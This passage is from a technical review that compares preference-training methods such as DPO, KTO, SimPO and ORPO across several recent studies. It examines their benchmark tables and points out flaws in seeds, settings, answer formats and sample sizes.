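Methods differ less on tests without free-form answers. Saeidi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO, KTO, IPO and a fourth method, and MMLU scores differed by less than a point across methods, both with and without SFT. Leaving out SFT raised the scores by about three points for every method. A model has little room to ramble on a multiple-choice test, so such a test would miss the main failure that Ethayarajh and colleagues saw.

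KTO does not need both responses to a prompt. On OpenAssistant data, a Mistral-7B model trained with KTO won 65.2% of comparisons with the SFT targets. When KTO used only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data, the model still won 63.1%. The model trained with DPO won 60.0%. The margins of error are nearly 4 points, so these results at most suggest that KTO is better than DPO here, and DPO clearly did not ruin the model.

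### A comparison across four model sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares eight training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. This single-author preprint covers about 240 training runs, all with the same software. The models trained on GSM8K problems, and the table shows the percentage of test problems they answered correctly in the required format. SGRPO is a form of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model learns from groups of its own answers.

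| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO was the worst method in the table at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters. SFT, by contrast, beat every method that learned from a fixed set of preferences at 1.5 billion parameters, but barely improved on the starting model at 7 billion.

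Li labels the starting models "base", but all of them were instruction-tuned, so the study does not measure how pretrained models respond to a method. DPO did better than SFT on the largest model, as it did on both instruction-tuned models in 2024, but worse at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Since the better method can change even when all the models are instruction-tuned, it is risky to attribute the 2024 reversal to instruction tuning alone.

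In a second experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO and 19 variants, including methods as different from DPO as KTO and ORPO, using five random seeds each. No variant was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple comparisons, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point.

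The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. ORPO averaged 53.9% and DPO 49.8%, a 4-point difference that would matter to most developers. Li states that five seeds gave an 80% chance of detecting an effect 0.8 times the typical variation between seeds. ORPO's effect was 2.48 times that variation and still missed the threshold for statistical significance. A bug also gave some runs the same data order whatever the seed. Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods had identical final losses for all five seeds, yet also reports accuracies that vary between seeds, so it is unclear how many independent runs the test compares.

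DPO-Positive was the second-best variant, at 53.6%. Like ORPO, it is designed to keep the probability of the chosen response from falling. The two methods' higher scores fit the earlier evidence on displacement, although neither lead was statistically reliable.

Li also tested the trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The best and worst of the five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.54 points apart on MATH. With 5,000 problems and scores near 27%, the sampling error of a single score is about 0.6 points, so the order of the methods on MATH is mostly noise. The models had trained only on GSM8K, and the result shows that this training had little effect outside GSM8K with any of the methods. It does not show how the methods would compare after training on MATH.

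### What produced the reversal?

Part of SimPO's rise at 7 billion parameters comes from the answer format. The main scores count an answer only if it follows a set pattern. Li also scored the answers with a more flexible rule that looks for a number anywhere in the text, and the ranking of the methods changed.

| Training at 7B | Strict format | Flexible format |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
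| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under the flexible rule, DPO comes first and SimPO is only slightly ahead of SFT. It is odd for a looser rule to lower a score by nearly 5 points. Li takes this as a sign of unusually good formatting. Another possibility is that the model gave a correct answer in the right format and then kept writing. The flexible rule in this software normally reads the last number in the text, so it could have picked up a later number instead of the answer.

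Format matters even more at 3 billion parameters. Before training, this instruction-tuned model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. SFT raised the strict score by 8 points but lowered the flexible score by 19, to 44.3%. The flexible score also fell to 42.9% with DPO and 40.6% with SimPO, so all three methods made the model worse at reaching the right number.

Li also ran SimPO with unusual settings, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, while other work uses a $\beta$ between 2 and 10. SimPO's $\beta$ multiplies a per-token average and DPO's multiplies a total, so the same value has quite different effects in the two methods. With Li's settings, the chosen response reaches the required margin only when its average log-probability is 5 nats per token above the rejected one's, a factor of about 148 in probability per token. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, half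 a nat per token is enough.

| Lead of the chosen response, in nats per token | Weight, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 | Weight, β = 2 and γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

With the low $\beta$, the weight on a pair hardly falls even after the model clearly separates the two responses. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between them, and SimPO has no reference model to limit the drift. This may explain its poor results on the smaller models. The settings were the same at every size, so they cannot explain the reversal by themselves, but they may damage a small model more easily.

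SFT and the preference methods also trained on different text. SFT used the solutions that come with GSM8K, while the preference pairs contained solutions written by the models. The GSM8K solutions may have been useful examples for a model that solved 31% of the problems, but no better than what a model that solved 76% already wrote. If so, SFT fell from first to last partly because the stronger model had less to learn from those solutions.

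The 7-billion-parameter runs also used LoRA, while the main runs at smaller sizes trained all the weights. Li compared the two approaches at 3 billion parameters and found that LoRA made little difference to SFT, DPO or SimPO, but did not run full training at 7 billion.

Some of the results come from a single run. At 3 billion parameters, SFT, KTO and SimPO each have one usable seed, while DPO's two seeds scored 16.5% and 12.4%, a gap as large as the average difference between DPO and SFT. At 7 billion, repeated runs gave identical scores because of the seed bug, so they count as one run. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at that size is close to what chance would produce on 1,319 test problems, but DPO's 7-point lead over SFT is more convincing.

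### The same methods on three model families

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three instruction-tuned models of similar size with six methods, using LoRA and versions of UltraFeedback, and examined how each method changed the models internally. The table gives MT-Bench conversation scores for four of the methods. The other two, PPO and GRPO, changed the scores by 0.15 points or less.

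| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

ORPO was applied with the same settings to three instruction-tuned models, and it ruined Llama, damaged Qwen and left SmolLM3 about as it was. No other method changed any score by more than 0.3 points, and each score comes from only 80 responses.

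The collapse may come from the learning rate rather than from ORPO's loss. Sinha and colleagues trained with ORPO at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, ten times the rate they used for DPO, KTO and SimPO. The lower rate may also explain why those three methods had so little effect, since LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. Their rate for KTO was a tenth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend.

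Sinha and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones using the models' internal representations. Before the study's preference training, the classifier was right for 77% of pairs with SmolLM3, 84% with Llama and 89% with Qwen. The models therefore already represented a good deal about the preferences in UltraFeedback, although some of this may have come from earlier preference training.

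| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| DPO | 76.7 | 80.3 | 84.7 |
| ORPO | 76.9 | 78.6 | 85.4 |
| SimPO | 76.6 | 84.6 | 89.1 |
| GRPO | 81.8 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| KTO | 92.2 | 95.8 | 97.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that KTO and GRPO make preferences easier to read from the models' representations, while DPO and ORPO make them harder to read in two of the three models. But they tested each method on the version of UltraFeedback that suited it, and the versions arrange responses differently. KTO's version, for example, contains separately rated responses instead of pairs. Sinha and colleagues do not report how the untrained models score on each version, so the large gains for KTO and GRPO may come partly from an easier test.

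DPO and SimPO used the same version, so comparing them is fairer. DPO lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 4 points on Llama and Qwen, and SimPO did not change it. Sinha and colleagues attribute DPO's effect to training directly on the difference between two log-probabilities, and group SimPO with PPO as a method that improves the model iteratively. However, SimPO also trains on log-probability differences in a fixed set of pairs, so it is a counterexample to this explanation. DPO and SimPO differ in the reference model, the averaging over tokens and the settings, and any of these could explain the different results.

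Sinha and colleagues also used crosscoders, which break down the internal states of two models into one common set of features. After DPO, many of the features a model shared with its earlier version pointed in a different direction, while after ORPO many were weaker. One feature that was highly active in the original Llama and Qwen models was much less active after ORPO, but the corresponding feature in SmolLM3 was not. This matches the conversation scores, which collapsed or fell only in Llama and Qwen. The researchers did not alter the features to see whether the answers changed, so the weakening may be a result of the damage rather than its cause.

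### How settings, data and task change the ranking

A fair comparison requires tuning each method separately, because the same settings do not suit them all. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the learning rate affected results more than any other setting. Li used one learning rate for every method, which may have favoured some methods over others.

Their experiments, which trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback after SFT, show how much changing a setting matters compared with changing the method.

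| Training | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 |
| ORPO | 36.5 |
| KTO, usual settings | 53.5 |
| KTO, β lowered to 0.01 | 54.0 |
| KTO, β raised to 0.5 | 45.0 |
| KTO, double weight on good responses | 43.0 |

Switching from DPO to KTO added 13.5 points, but a poor choice of one KTO setting removed 8 to 11 of them. The best setting also depends on the model. For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 0.05 for Llama-3 8B after SFT, 0.10 without SFT, and 0.25 for the instruction-tuned version. So when a model seems to do better with one method than another, part of the difference may come from how well each method's settings suit that model.

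*IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared methods after tuning each one. The table shows the methods' length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores. The two Llama columns use the same starting model but different preference data.

| Training | Mistral-7B after SFT | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first dataset | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 18.0 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
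| DPO | 15.1 | 25.4 | 39.0 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 11.5 | 19.8 | 35.9 | 48.0 |
| KTO | 12.3 | 24.4 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| ORPO | 15.1 | 24.2 | 27.0 | 35.7 |
| SimPO | 21.8 | 32.8 | 43.5 | 50.7 |

With tuned settings, SimPO is the best of these five methods in every column, a much more stable result than in Li's comparison. The order of the other four changes even when the model stays the same. Moving to the second dataset raised IPO by 12 points, which put it ahead of DPO, but raised KTO by only 1.

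SimPO's lead depends on the benchmark and on careful tuning. On Arena-Hard, it was only 1 point ahead of DPO with either Llama dataset. Jang and colleagues found that SimPO's results varied widely with the margin $\gamma$. They count two settings to tune for SimPO and one for DPO, not including the learning rate, so choosing the best run gives SimPO more chances to do well. Their own method replaces the fixed margin with one that a classifier estimates for each pair. It scored 52.3 in the last column, higher than SimPO, but only 17.8 on Mistral-7B after SFT.

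The task can matter as much as the data. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tested 17 methods in more than 3,500 runs on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained a separate starting model for each task and tried three values for each of three settings per method. A larger Gemma model then compared the trained models' answers to 200 prompts with the starting model's answers.

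DPO won 69% of comparisons on both summaries and dialogue, while IPO won 69% on summaries but only 51% on dialogue. Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the consistently best methods, but its dialogue score does not support that. The judge was accurate only about 70% of the time, so differences of a few points are unreliable, but IPO's 18-point gap between the two tasks is too large to dismiss. They collected new preferences during DPO training, so their results may not apply to DPO on a fixed dataset. They did not test SimPO or ORPO.

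For models that have already had SFT, how much the method, its settings and the model each affect the results varies across these comparisons. With tuned settings, the gap between the best and worst of the five methods was 10 to 19 points on AlpacaEval 2, far more than the one point Li attributes to the loss. A bad setting can lower a score by about as much as this gap, and changing the preference data changed some methods' scores by 10 points or more and others' hardly at all. A ranking of methods on one model therefore applies to another only if the settings, data and task suit the methods equally well in both cases, which few studies check.

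The preference method seems to matter more for pretrained models, at least for whether they learn to give a finished answer. KTO and DPO performed about equally well on the Llama models after SFT, but their results clearly differed without it. This finding comes from one study of models released in 2023, with a single learning rate. The larger comparisons from 2025 and 2026 cannot confirm it, because Li, Sinha, Jang, Spangher and their colleagues all started from models that had already had SFT or further training. They also did not test ORPO on a pretrained model, although it should suit one best.
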